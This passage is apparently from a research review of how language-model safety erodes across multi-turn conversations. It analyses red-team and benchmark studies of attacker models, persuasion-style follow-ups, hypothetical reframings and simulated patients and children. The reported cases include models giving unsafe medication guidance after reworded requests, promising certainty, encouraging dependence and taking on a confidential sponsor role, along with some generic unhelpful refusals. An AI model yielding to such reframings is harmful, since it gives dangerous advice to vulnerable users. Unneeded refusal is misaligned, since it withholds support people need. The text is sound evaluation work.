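The late peaks are more interesting, because a mixture of constant risks can't make the pooled hazard rise. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard rose again in steps 14 to 19, so something about those agents' situation changed. It may not have been the length of the conversation. Every message included how many of the 20 minutes had passed, and the models could have been responding to that.

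*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a much smaller study, looked at first failures in newer models under adversarial pressure. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with an attacker model trained to write hostile requests. The attacker pursued five harmful goals against each model, in one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. Three judges scored every reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a conversation failed when at least two judges gave a reply a 4 or 5.

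Four of the 15 conversations failed. Three of the failures came in the first round, and the judges unanimously gave them the maximum score. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first and complied in round two, after the attacker recast the request as legitimate professional work. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied in the early rounds and then settled near the score for refusal. Owiredu-Ashley suggests the models may have detected the hostile intent and become more resistant.

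Fifteen conversations are too few to establish that. Three of the 15 failed in the first round, a rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. None of the 11 conversations remaining after round two failed, but even if the true rate of later failure were 24%, a sample of 11 would contain no failures about one time in 20. Two of the three first-round failures also involved the same goal, a fabricated academic abstract, so the concentration of early failures may just reflect one easy task. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford to run them.

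Scores that drift towards refusal could partly reflect weaker attacks. In preliminary runs of up to 30 rounds, the attacker model abandoned its goal after about 15 and started thanking the other model for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley then cut the test to ten rounds and instructed the attacker to stay on task, but its attacks may still have weakened.

### Fading attention to early instructions

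One explanation for lasting failure is that instructions at the start of a conversation lose influence as more text follows them. Developers and operators usually put their rules in a system prompt, which is text placed before the first user message. When a language model produces the next word, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to every earlier piece of text. These weights add up to one, so later text can reduce the share that goes to the system prompt.

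In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the incoming message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer followed the prompt. In 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, the model gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to adopt the other copy's. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt within eight rounds.

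If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 100 tokens (word fragments) followed by 200 tokens per turn would receive 33% of the attention after one turn, 9% after five and 2% after 20. The share would fall steeply and then slowly, much like the curves from Salmani and Lewis. In a smaller Llama 2 model, however, Li and colleagues found that the prompt's share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between rounds. They showed that attention and obedience declined together, but only hypothesized a causal link. A technique that boosts attention to the prompt made the models more stable for a given loss of performance, which modestly supports the hypothesis.

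Both models are now very old, but newer models still drift. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow users' rules over 50 turns, found that accuracy declined even when the user set just one rule at the start. When users added or replaced rules at random points, accuracy fell by 27% on average between the first and last turns.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. The models played students with ADHD in 14-turn conversations, and four model judges rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The decline was again faster at first. The score dropped about eight points between the first two ratings, then about 2.4 points from each rating to the next. A line with a bend fitted the scores much better than a straight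 line. But Leins and colleagues placed the bend where reminders could first take effect, and they fitted the line to averages over many conversations, so the bend isn't evidence of a threshold in any single conversation.

The reminders are the best evidence here for fading influence. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. When the full description was repeated three times, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over intervals without one. Instructions naming the symptoms that had faded worked best, slowing the decline by 87%, but nothing stopped it completely.

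Not every study finds a continuing decline. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the word-by-word predictions of three small and mid-sized open models diverged from those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. They conclude that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. Their main statistical evidence is a regression of the change in divergence on its current level:

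D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

A negative b means that divergence tends to fall after it has been high, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. Their estimates of b without reminders ranged from about −0.96 to −1.43.

However, b is about −1 for pure noise around a constant level, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more ordinary one. Adding a slow upward trend to that noise would barely change b in conversations of about eight turns. The regression is therefore evidence against runaway drift but has little power to rule out slow decline. The effect of reminders on the estimated level was also less consistent than the paper suggests, since the level rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B.

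A more basic problem with fading attention as an explanation for unsafe replies is that it should affect conversations of similar length to a similar degree, whatever their subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked an internal signal of how close three open models were to their usual assistant role. The models drifted from that role most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations stayed generally stable, so content evidently matters as well as length. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusal doesn't depend on an opening prompt the way an operator's rule against acting as a therapist does. Fading attention is therefore a more natural explanation for declining policy adherence than for declining refusal.

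### Consistency with earlier replies

Another explanation is that once a model has given part of a harmful answer, it tends to give more of it, because that is the most natural continuation of the text.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They built conversations from two collections of harmful requests, placing similar requests next to each other. After refusing one request, the models refused the next about 90% of the time. After complying, they complied again 67% to 70% of the time. These two probabilities would add up to 1 if the previous reply made no difference, but they added up to nearly 1.6. The most recent reply had the most influence, and replies two or three turns back had less.

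With these figures, if every conversation began with a refusal, the refusal rate would fall from 100% to 90%, then 84%, then 81%, before levelling off at around 77%. So strong persistence in both directions produces a decline that soon stops. The Llama figures from Salmani and Lewis require a much smaller chance of returning to safety, which seems plausible when the user keeps demanding the same thing.

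Some of the measured persistence probably comes from similarity between neighbouring requests rather than from the model's history. If two neighbouring requests are both blatantly dangerous, a model will tend to refuse both, even if it has no memory of the first. Simhi and colleagues checked for this with Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the question the same and varying what the model had done just before. The two probabilities then added up to only 1.17 for one collection and 1.05 for the other, which suggests that the previous reply still has an influence, but a far weaker one. Persistence also mostly disappeared when they shuffled the requests so that neighbours were unrelated. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but shuffling would also remove any persistence caused by similar requests.

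They also found that refusing and complying occupied more clearly separated regions of the models' internal activity than, for example, correct and incorrect factual answers did. Behaviours with greater separation were more persistent. They couldn't repeat the refusal test on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 because the companies' filters interfered.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later answers. Models kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less prone to this second effect, but it disappeared in models that think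 before answering. The experiment measured arithmetic rather than safety, but it shows that length and earlier errors can both contribute to a decline, and how to separate their effects.

### How to find a threshold

The two explanations make different predictions about a single conversation.

| | Fading attention | Consistency with earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsafe reply | Rises gradually | Stays level until a concession, then jumps |
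| After several refusals | Keeps rising | Stays low or falls |
| After someone restates the rules | Drops, then rises again | Changes little while the concession stays in the history |
| After someone replaces an unsafe reply with a refusal | Changes little | Drops |

The ups and downs that Leins and colleagues observed around their reminders fit the middle column. The settling towards refusal in *ADVERSA* fits the right-hand column, though this is based on only 11 conversations. The curves from Salmani and Lewis fit either column.

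To find a threshold, researchers would have to generate many replies at every turn of the same conversation. With 50 replies per turn, the standard error of the unsafe rate is at most seven percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish a jump from 5% to 85% from a steady climb, but not to detect a jump of ten points. Researchers could then fit two models to each conversation, one in which the unsafe rate changes smoothly and one in which it switches once between two levels. They could compare the models by how well each predicts held-out replies.

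When a statistical model can place the switch at any turn, random noise will often look like a switch, so the usual significance tests give too many false positives. Researchers can correct for this by simulating data from the smooth model and counting how often an equally strong switch appears by chance. Alternatively, they can locate the switch with half of the replies and measure its size with the other half, which also avoids the bias that Smith and Ell described. Neither method can detect a threshold after the last turn tested, perhaps hundreds of messages into a conversation.

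Salmani and Lewis could learn a lot without new experiments. They have 2,500 long conversations per model and request, each with 51 labels, but they published only averages. If each conversation stays unsafe after its first unsafe reply, its label should change at most once. If instead half of all replies are unsafe and each is independent of the last, the label should change at about 25 of the 50 steps from one reply to the next.

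Their branching trees allow an even better test. At many points, the model must have given both a safe and an unsafe reply to the same message after the same history. Comparing what followed each reply would show how much one unsafe reply raises the risk of another. The simulated user would also have reacted differently to the two replies, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the unsafe reply and the user's reaction to it.

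## Model families given identical user turns

Salmani and Lewis's curves can't be used to determine which model holds up best under the same treatment, because each model was tested against a copy of itself. Scripted user turns are a better basis for judging this because no model gets an easier user than another. They also let researchers compare models scenario by scenario instead of only on average.

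Even when one simulator talks to every model, the user turns differ because the simulator responds to what each model says. A model that partly complies at turn 2 gets a follow-up that builds on its answer, while a model that refuses gets another version of the original request. By turn 5 the two are answering different questions, which accounts for part of the gap between their curves. Adversarial comparisons of model families, such as Cisco's, instead measure how well a model resists a determined attacker.

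Even when every model receives the same scripted user turns, the conversations can differ by turn 2, because the history then includes each model's own first reply. Jamil and Schmitt point out that their medication test, TAF-MED, would isolate the effect of the follow-ups better if every model continued from the same safe first reply.

Scripts can also produce conversations that make little sense. In one medication scenario, about a baby with a fever, the last message asks how often to give "that antibiotic". The question fit Llama 4 Maverick's conversation because the model had just named one, but a model that had refused would be asked about a drug nobody had mentioned. Some scripted users also ask for a name again after getting it at turn 2, which a real user would have little reason to do.

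### Eight models on the medication test

The 500 scenarios cover ten kinds of medical problem, including dental abscesses, infected wounds and fever in infants. Of the 500 scenarios, 200 are serious, 200 critical and 100 life-threatening. Qwen3-Max-Thinking drafted the user's messages, and GPT-5.2 flagged possible problems before the physicians' review. In July 2026 Jamil and Schmitt ran the scenarios on eight models with no system prompt or tools. They minimized randomness where they could and switched off reasoning modes where the provider allowed it.

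| Model | Unsafe, turn 1 | Unsafe, turn 2 | Unsafe, turn 3 | Collapse rate | Safe first replies | Unsafe at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 24.4% | 418 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 38.8% | 417 | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 48.5% | 398 | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 396 | 74.2% |
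| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 70.9% | 327 | 80.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 219 | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 81.9% | 371 | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% | 369 | 97.2% |
| All eight | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 61.4% | 2,915 | 71.6% |

Each model's 95% confidence interval extends at most about five points either way, so most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

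Every model did worse at turn 2 than at turn 1, by anywhere from 11 points for Grok to 65 for Gemini. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark with adversarial prompts, found similar timing, with the median safety score falling by about three points at the first follow-up and by one at the second.

The overall unsafe rate fell by ten points at turn 3. The hazard, which is the share of conversations with no earlier unsafe reply that produce one at a given turn, fell much further. Calculated from Jamil and Schmitt's counts, it was 26% at turn 1, 54% at turn 2 and 17% at turn 3. Only 225 of the 2,122 unsafe replies at turn 3 were the first in their conversation. The lower hazard doesn't show that the models became safer, because the conversations most likely to fail may already have failed by then.

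Recovery after a failure is easier to interpret, and it varies widely between models. After an unsafe second reply, Grok and Claude Sonnet gave a safe third reply about 52% of the time. The rate was 33% for Claude Opus, 16% to 18% for DeepSeek and the two GPT models, 9% for Gemini and 4% for Llama. In one recovery, a user with an infection spreading from a tooth into the neck asked Claude Opus which antibiotic to take. It refused and told the user to go to an emergency room. When the user made the question hypothetical, it listed several antibiotics. At turn 3 it refused again, remarking that the user was asking the same thing a third way, but the user already had the names of the antibiotics from turn 2.

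The two Claude models are next to each other in the table, as are the two GPT models, which suggests that models in the same family behave similarly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit using single messages, likewise found that refusal varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, although the difference was not statistically significant with so few models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are about a year older than the Claude and GPT models here, so their high rates may reflect their age more than the behavior of Google's or Meta's current models.

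### How far to trust the ranking

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Jamil and Schmitt had previously tested seven of the models with settings that varied between models. When they repeated the test with uniform settings, GPT-5.4's collapse rate was 17.7 points lower. Grok's unsafe rate at turn 1 was 12.2 points lower, which moved it from the second-highest of the seven to the lowest. Grok had the lowest collapse rate in both tests.

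The judge, GPT-4o, seems to have understated the decline slightly. In the 400 conversations that the physicians labelled, the collapse rate was 54.7% by GPT-4o's labels and 60.1% by the physicians'. GPT-4o labelled two of 570 safe replies unsafe, but it labelled 51 of 582 unsafe replies safe or leaky. These errors affected the first turn less, where the unsafe rate by GPT-4o's labels was only 1.3 points too low. The models' order was almost the same under both sets of labels. The physicians agreed on 92.2% of replies before discussing them, and most of their disagreements involved the leaky category.

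Reply length may also play a part. Grok's replies were the shortest, with a median of 149 words, and Gemini's were by far the longest, at 577. Since one piece of usable guidance makes a whole reply unsafe, longer replies have more chances to fail. Length can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 wrote replies of almost the same length but collapsed at quite different rates.

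### The question changes as well as the turn

The user's first message asks directly for medication guidance, and the follow-ups pursue the same goal in seven ways. Three are practical, such as asking about doses or what to request at a pharmacy. The other four are indirect and present the question as general, hypothetical or about somebody else. The unsafe rates below combine Jamil and Schmitt's counts and cover only conversations in which the first reply was safe.

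| Kind of follow-up | Unsafe, turn 2 | Unsafe, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 32% | 35% |
| Indirect | 72% | 50% |
| All | 54% | 43% |

The kind of question matters more than whether it comes second or third. The partial recovery at turn 3 comes entirely from the indirect questions. Their share of follow-ups barely changed, from about 55% at turn 2 to 53% at turn 3, so a different mix doesn't explain the recovery. It may occur because a second attempt makes the user's aim more obvious, as it apparently did for Claude Opus, or because some third messages refer to information the model never gave.

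The jump at turn 2 is harder to attribute to the length of the conversation because the wording also changed at that turn. Sending the follow-ups as opening messages wouldn't be a clean control either. Naming the usual antibiotic for a sinus infection is ordinary textbook information in a new conversation, but it is unsafe here because the user has already announced a plan to treat a serious illness without a doctor. So the models are mostly failing to apply what the user said one message earlier. Jamil and Schmitt suggest something similar, though they note that their test can't identify the mechanism. Fading attention seems an unlikely cause after a single exchange of a few hundred words.

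A better control would put the user's declaration and the indirect question in one opening message. If the unsafe rate were still around 72%, the wording would explain the jump. If it were much lower, the intervening refusal or the separation between the two messages would have to be contributing to the jump.

### Which model declines most steeply?

Even with identical user turns, which model's curve is steeper depends on how steepness is measured. From turn 1 to turn 2, Llama 4 Maverick's unsafe rate rose from 55.0% to 83.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 16.2% to 40.4%. Llama's curve is steeper by difference (28.4 points versus 24.2), but Claude's is steeper by ratio (a factor of 2.5 versus 1.5).

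The ratio also depends on whether the curve shows unsafe or safe replies. With leaky replies counted as safe, Llama's safe rate fell from 45.0% to 16.6%, a relative drop of 63%, while Claude's fell from 83.8% to 59.6%, a relative drop of 29%. Llama's decline is again steeper on this measure.

| Model | Rise in unsafe rate, turn 1 to 2 | Ratio of unsafe rates | Share of safe replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
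| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 points | 3.5 | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.6 points | 3.0 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.4 points | 3.2 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 38.4 points | 2.1 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.0 points | 2.6 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4 points | 1.5 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 points | 2.5 | 29% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.0 points | 1.7 | 13% |

Llama has the flattest curve of the eight by the ratio of final to starting unsafe rate, but the third steepest by the share of safe replies lost. The rankings differ because Llama starts at 55% unsafe, so its rate can't double, whereas Claude starts at 16% and could multiply its rate by six. The starting rate also limits the rise in percentage points, to 45 for Llama and 84 for Claude.

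These three measures suit different purposes. The difference gives the extra harm: among 1,000 users like those in the test, Llama would give 284 more unsafe replies at turn 2 than at turn 1, and Claude 242 more. The ratio indicates how badly a single-message test understates the risk at the next turn, and by this measure Claude's good first-turn score is more misleading than Llama's score. The share of safe replies lost is probably the best of the three for judging whether safeguards last, because it compares the loss with the number of replies that were safe at turn 1.

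With three equally spaced turns, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is half the difference between the last value and the first, so the middle value has no effect on it. By this measure, Claude Sonnet's unsafe rate rises by 2.6 points per turn and Llama's by 14.2. Grok's falls by 1.4, which would suggest it became safer, even though nearly a quarter of its safe conversations collapsed.

### Simulated children

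*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* uses fitted lines of this kind to summarize longer conversations in its benchmark, KIDBench. The follow-up questions come from Gemma 4 31B, which simulates a child aged 7 to 11. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, ten in each of ten categories, each with a goal for the simulated child. In one scenario, the child has heard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and keeps asking innocent questions that push towards an explanation unsuitable for that age. Each of 12 models answered five questions per scenario. Three people checked 100 of the simulated questions and rated 70% clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all.

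DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored each reply from 1 to 5 on content safety, fit to the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting, which includes referral to a trusted adult. The overall score is the average of these five scores. The researchers ran the test once without telling the model the user's age and once with the age given in a system instruction. In the table, positive numbers are points lost per turn and negative numbers are points gained.

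| Model | Overall, age not stated | Overall, age stated | Content safety, age not stated | Emotional support, age not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
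| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The two small Llama models lost between 0.12 and 0.22 points per turn, while GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed nearly level. Llama 3.3 70B lost roughly 0.8 points between the first reply and the fifth, declining about as fast as the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so size doesn't fully explain the difference.

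According to the paper, the decline comes mainly from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, particularly in the Llama models, and not from a general increase in harmful content. That fits the Llama rows. A bare "I can't help with that" scores well on content safety and badly on nearly everything else, so these models could look stable in a test that only counted refusals. It fits the other families less well. When the age wasn't stated, content safety fell faster than any other score in eight of the 12 models. Qwen 3 8B lost it about three times as fast as Llama 3.3 70B did, despite a much flatter overall curve. (The content safety score also covers factual accuracy, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous reply.)

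Averages across topics hide some steep declines. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score was almost flat overall but fell 0.28 points per turn in conversations about sexual content. Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.57 points per turn in conversations about family and peers, while GPT-5 Mini lost less than 0.1 in every category. Most models declined little on harmless questions. Each of these figures is based on only ten conversations, so the exact values are uncertain.

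Stating the child's age raised the scores but didn't significantly change how fast they fell. Scores also fell when the age wasn't stated, but the model may have worked out from the follow-up questions that it was talking to a child and adapted, which would offset some of the decline.

The paper also reports the drop from the first reply to the worst later one. The largest was 0.959 points, which must be an average over conversations because single replies are scored in steps of 0.2. This measure exaggerates decline because it uses the worst reply, a bias the slope avoids. If a model's scores vary randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.5, the worst of four later replies will still fall about 0.5 points below the first on average.

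Another result suggests that further training can change a model's slope. After a version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on good answers to children, its loss per turn fell from about 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.03. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both selected the training answers and judged the test, so part of the improvement may reflect its preferences.

### Does the first reply predict the rest?

Single-message tests identify, to some extent, the models that hold up in longer conversations. The ranking of Jamil and Schmitt's models by unsafe first replies correlates at 0.81 with their ranking by collapse rate, and the four best models are the same in both. Four of the 28 pairs of models change order, because GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick give more unsafe first replies than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro but have lower collapse rates. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found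 a correlation of 0.73 between single-turn and multi-turn scores, but some models changed rank considerably. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place in the single-turn ranking to first in the multi-turn ranking, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

Llama's two reversals are somewhat doubtful. Its collapse rate is calculated from the 219 scenarios where it began safely, and DeepSeek's from the 371 where it did. The comparison therefore no longer uses identical user turns, and Llama's 219 scenarios are presumably the ones where the danger was most obvious. The gap between the two models is also small, and their order held in only about 80% of the statistical resamples. Comparing them on the scenarios where both began safely would be fairer.

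Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied a different sort of follow-up in *Useless but Safe?*. Their 398 opening requests look harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student's question about how people impersonate celebrities on social media. In some conversations the user explains this purpose, and in others the user only rephrases, objects or briefly acknowledges the reply. The researchers fixed the order of these moves in advance and had Gemini 3 Flash word each one to fit the conversation, so the user turns are partly scripted and partly simulated. They report conversation lengths of 4 to 12 messages, or two to six turns.

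GPT-5.2 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. Three of the 14 models had almost identical rates of harmful first replies, at 7.8% for GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3 235B and 7.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the user explained the harmless purpose, 12% of conversations with Claude Haiku had at least one harmful reply, compared with 27% for GPT-5 Mini and 54% for Qwen3.

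More turns give a model more chances to fail, which explains some of the increase, but the average harmfulness of individual replies also rose, from 1.72 to 2.56. Some of that rise may be a consequence of giving legitimate users what they need. Claude Haiku's first replies contained 20% of the information useful for the harmless purpose, and its whole conversations contained 50%. But Qwen3 gave harmful replies more often than GPT-5 Mini without being more useful, since its conversations contained 71% of that information and GPT-5 Mini's contained 75%.

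Zheng and colleagues draw two conclusions about first replies that seem to conflict. Conversations that began with a firm refusal ended about as harmful as the others, with average scores between 3.0 and 3.3 whatever the starting point. But in a regression that controlled for the model, conversation length and number of clarifications, a first reply that was one point more harmful predicted a final score 0.56 points higher.

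Both can be true because they define the starting point differently. Zheng and colleagues grouped conversations by how useful the first reply was for the harmless purpose, and called it a hard refusal if it contained none of the useful information. The regression uses how harmful the first reply was. A reply can be high on one measure and low on the other. The groups could therefore have started with fairly similar levels of harmfulness, which would make it unsurprising that they ended at similar levels.

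The outcome measure also matters because the final score is the highest harmfulness score in the whole conversation, including the first reply. Suppose the later replies always peak at 3, whatever happened at the start.

| Harmfulness of first reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the conversation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A firm refusal (score 1) has no advantage here over a looser answer (score 3). But a straight line through the five points has a slope of 0.5, close to the reported 0.56, even though the first reply doesn't influence any later one. The apparent predictive power comes entirely from conversations that had already gone wrong at turn 1.

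Predicting only the later replies avoids this problem, and the medication test allows it. Across Jamil and Schmitt's eight models, the second reply was unsafe 89% of the time after an unsafe first reply and 54% of the time after a safe one. The first reply helps predict the second, possibly because some scenarios are harder than others at every turn. Every model shows this pattern, but the gap varies. After unsafe and safe first replies respectively, the rates were 68% and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 98% and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a safe first reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro was little reassurance about the second.

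## How pressure from the user changes the curve

Identical user turns allow a fair comparison of models, but they show how each model behaves with only one kind of user. The same model can have a much steeper or flatter curve with a different user, so the slope depends on both.

Because a model's reply depends on the conversation so far, each history h carries some chance r(h) that the next reply is unsafe. That chance depends only on the model. The per-turn unsafe rate also depends on which histories actually occur:

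u(t) = sum over all histories h of w(h, t) × r(h)

Here w(h, t) is the share of conversations that have history h just before the reply at turn t. The user writes part of every history, so w depends on the user as well as the model. Changing the user can therefore make u(t) rise, fall or stay level while r stays the same. For example, if a user made a dangerous request at turn 1 and then asked only for pasta recipes, almost any model's curve would improve after turn 1.

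None of this shows that the user matters much in practice. If a model were about equally safe in all the histories that realistic users produce, how those histories are weighted would make little difference. Testing this requires changing only the user while keeping the model and opening requests the same.

### One model, three users

In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) ran this test on GPT-4.1-mini with 466 risky medical questions and four turns per conversation. One version of the user sent follow-ups written in advance. Another used persuasion tactics in the same order but reworded each message after seeing the model's reply. The third freely chose which kind of pressure to apply next.

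| Follow-up messages | Unsafe, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Same tactics, reworded | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| Tactics chosen freely | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |

The curves start at the same level, but the unsafe rate rises by 16, 21 or 43 points at turn 2, depending on the user. GPT-4.1-mini's safety seems to decline over two turns with the prewritten messages but all at once with the freest user, so whether a model declines gradually or suddenly may also depend on the user.

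The model under attack matters at least as much. Sheoran and Hao tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the same free-choosing attacker, played by GPT-4o-mini. Claude's unsafe rate started at 31.8%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's, but then fell to 28.3%, 10.5% and 4.1%. Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies.

Claude's curve also depended on the attacker. When another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages, the unsafe rate rose from 32.8% at turn 1 to 49.4% at turn 2. (The later turns of that run are unusable, because the attacking copy increasingly refused to write the messages and the software passed its refusals on as if the user had sent them.)

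A curve can rise even when the tested model has no chance to deteriorate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave an attacker model up to 15 rounds to make an AI agent break the rules of its task. The agent began every round in a new session, while the attacker remembered all earlier rounds. Across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of attacks that had succeeded rose from 0.3% after one round to 11.4% after 15.

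Repeated trying doesn't seem to explain this rise, though it would also produce one. On three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues compared attackers with and without a memory of their earlier attempts. With the same limit of 15 attempts, those with a memory succeeded in 13 of 36 cases and those without in none, so the attackers were learning from their earlier attempts. When the agent could also remember earlier rounds, attacks succeeded less often, in 17 of 54 cases instead of 31, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the attacker were wearing the agent down.

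### Patients who react to the chatbot

Cheng and colleagues published the clearest comparison of this kind for emotional support in January 2026. They had 50 simulated patients talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, once following a preset path and once reacting to the chatbot's replies. Each conversation ended at the first breach of the rules or at turn 20.

| Model | Breached, preset | Breached, reactive | Mean turn of breach, preset | Mean turn of breach, reactive |
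|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87% | 88% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

When patients reacted, the average breach came more than four turns earlier, but the share of conversations that ended in a breach hardly changed. Reporting only that share would have hidden the difference in timing.

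The means leave out the conversations without a breach. Counting each of those as 20 turns gives averages of 10.6 turns for preset patients and 6.5 for reactive ones, so the gap shrinks only slightly, from 4.6 turns to 4.1. But it changes which model breaches earliest with preset patients. Grok-3 does in the table, but DeepSeek-Chat has the lowest average when all conversations are included (9.4 turns), because Grok-3 got through 11 of its 50 preset conversations without a breach and DeepSeek-Chat got through only one. With reactive patients, DeepSeek-Chat is still the earliest, at 5.6 turns.

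The timing of a breach also depends partly on the script. In the preset plan, the patient builds trust in turns 1 to 6, tests small departures from the rules in turns 7 to 12, and applies the heaviest pressure from turn 13. Had Cheng and colleagues started with ten turns of small talk, the average breach would probably have come later even with the same models. The reactive patients were also told to escalate more aggressively and aim for a breach in fewer turns, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reacting to the model from the effect of escalating faster.

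One reactive patient was a 29-year-old man who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health system. He wanted a private sponsor who would keep everything off the record, and Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually agreed to strict, confidential check-ins every night. Taking on a role like this made up only about a fifth of breaches. The most common breach was promising certainty, such as telling patients they would definitely be fine. This accounted for 56.5% of breaches with preset patients and 48.5% with reactive ones. Language that encouraged dependence on the chatbot made up another 12%, and direct medical advice and permissive language about self-harm were less common. The early breaches are therefore mostly excessive reassurance, and a curve for dangerous advice alone could look quite different.

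Reactive patients also tended to draw out mostly one type of breach, while preset conversations with similar patients produced more of a mixture. This fits how reactive patients kept pushing wherever the model's resistance had already weakened. There were also more breaches in Chinese conversations than in English ones.

GPT-5.2 played the patients, and a single GPT-5.2 agent both judged the replies and planned the next push. Cheng and colleagues checked the logs for 20 randomly chosen patients by hand, but they didn't compare the simulated patients with real ones. Using simulated patients could change the direction of a slope as well as its size. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of conversations with real and simulated users, found that flattery and agreement between real people and a model reinforced each other from turn to turn, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model pulled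 back at the next turn.

### Single messages and longer attacks

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for the technology company Cisco. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, argues in a blog post about the results that protection has to come from outside the model, and mentions its own product, AI Defense. High failure rates are good for its business, though that doesn't make these figures wrong.

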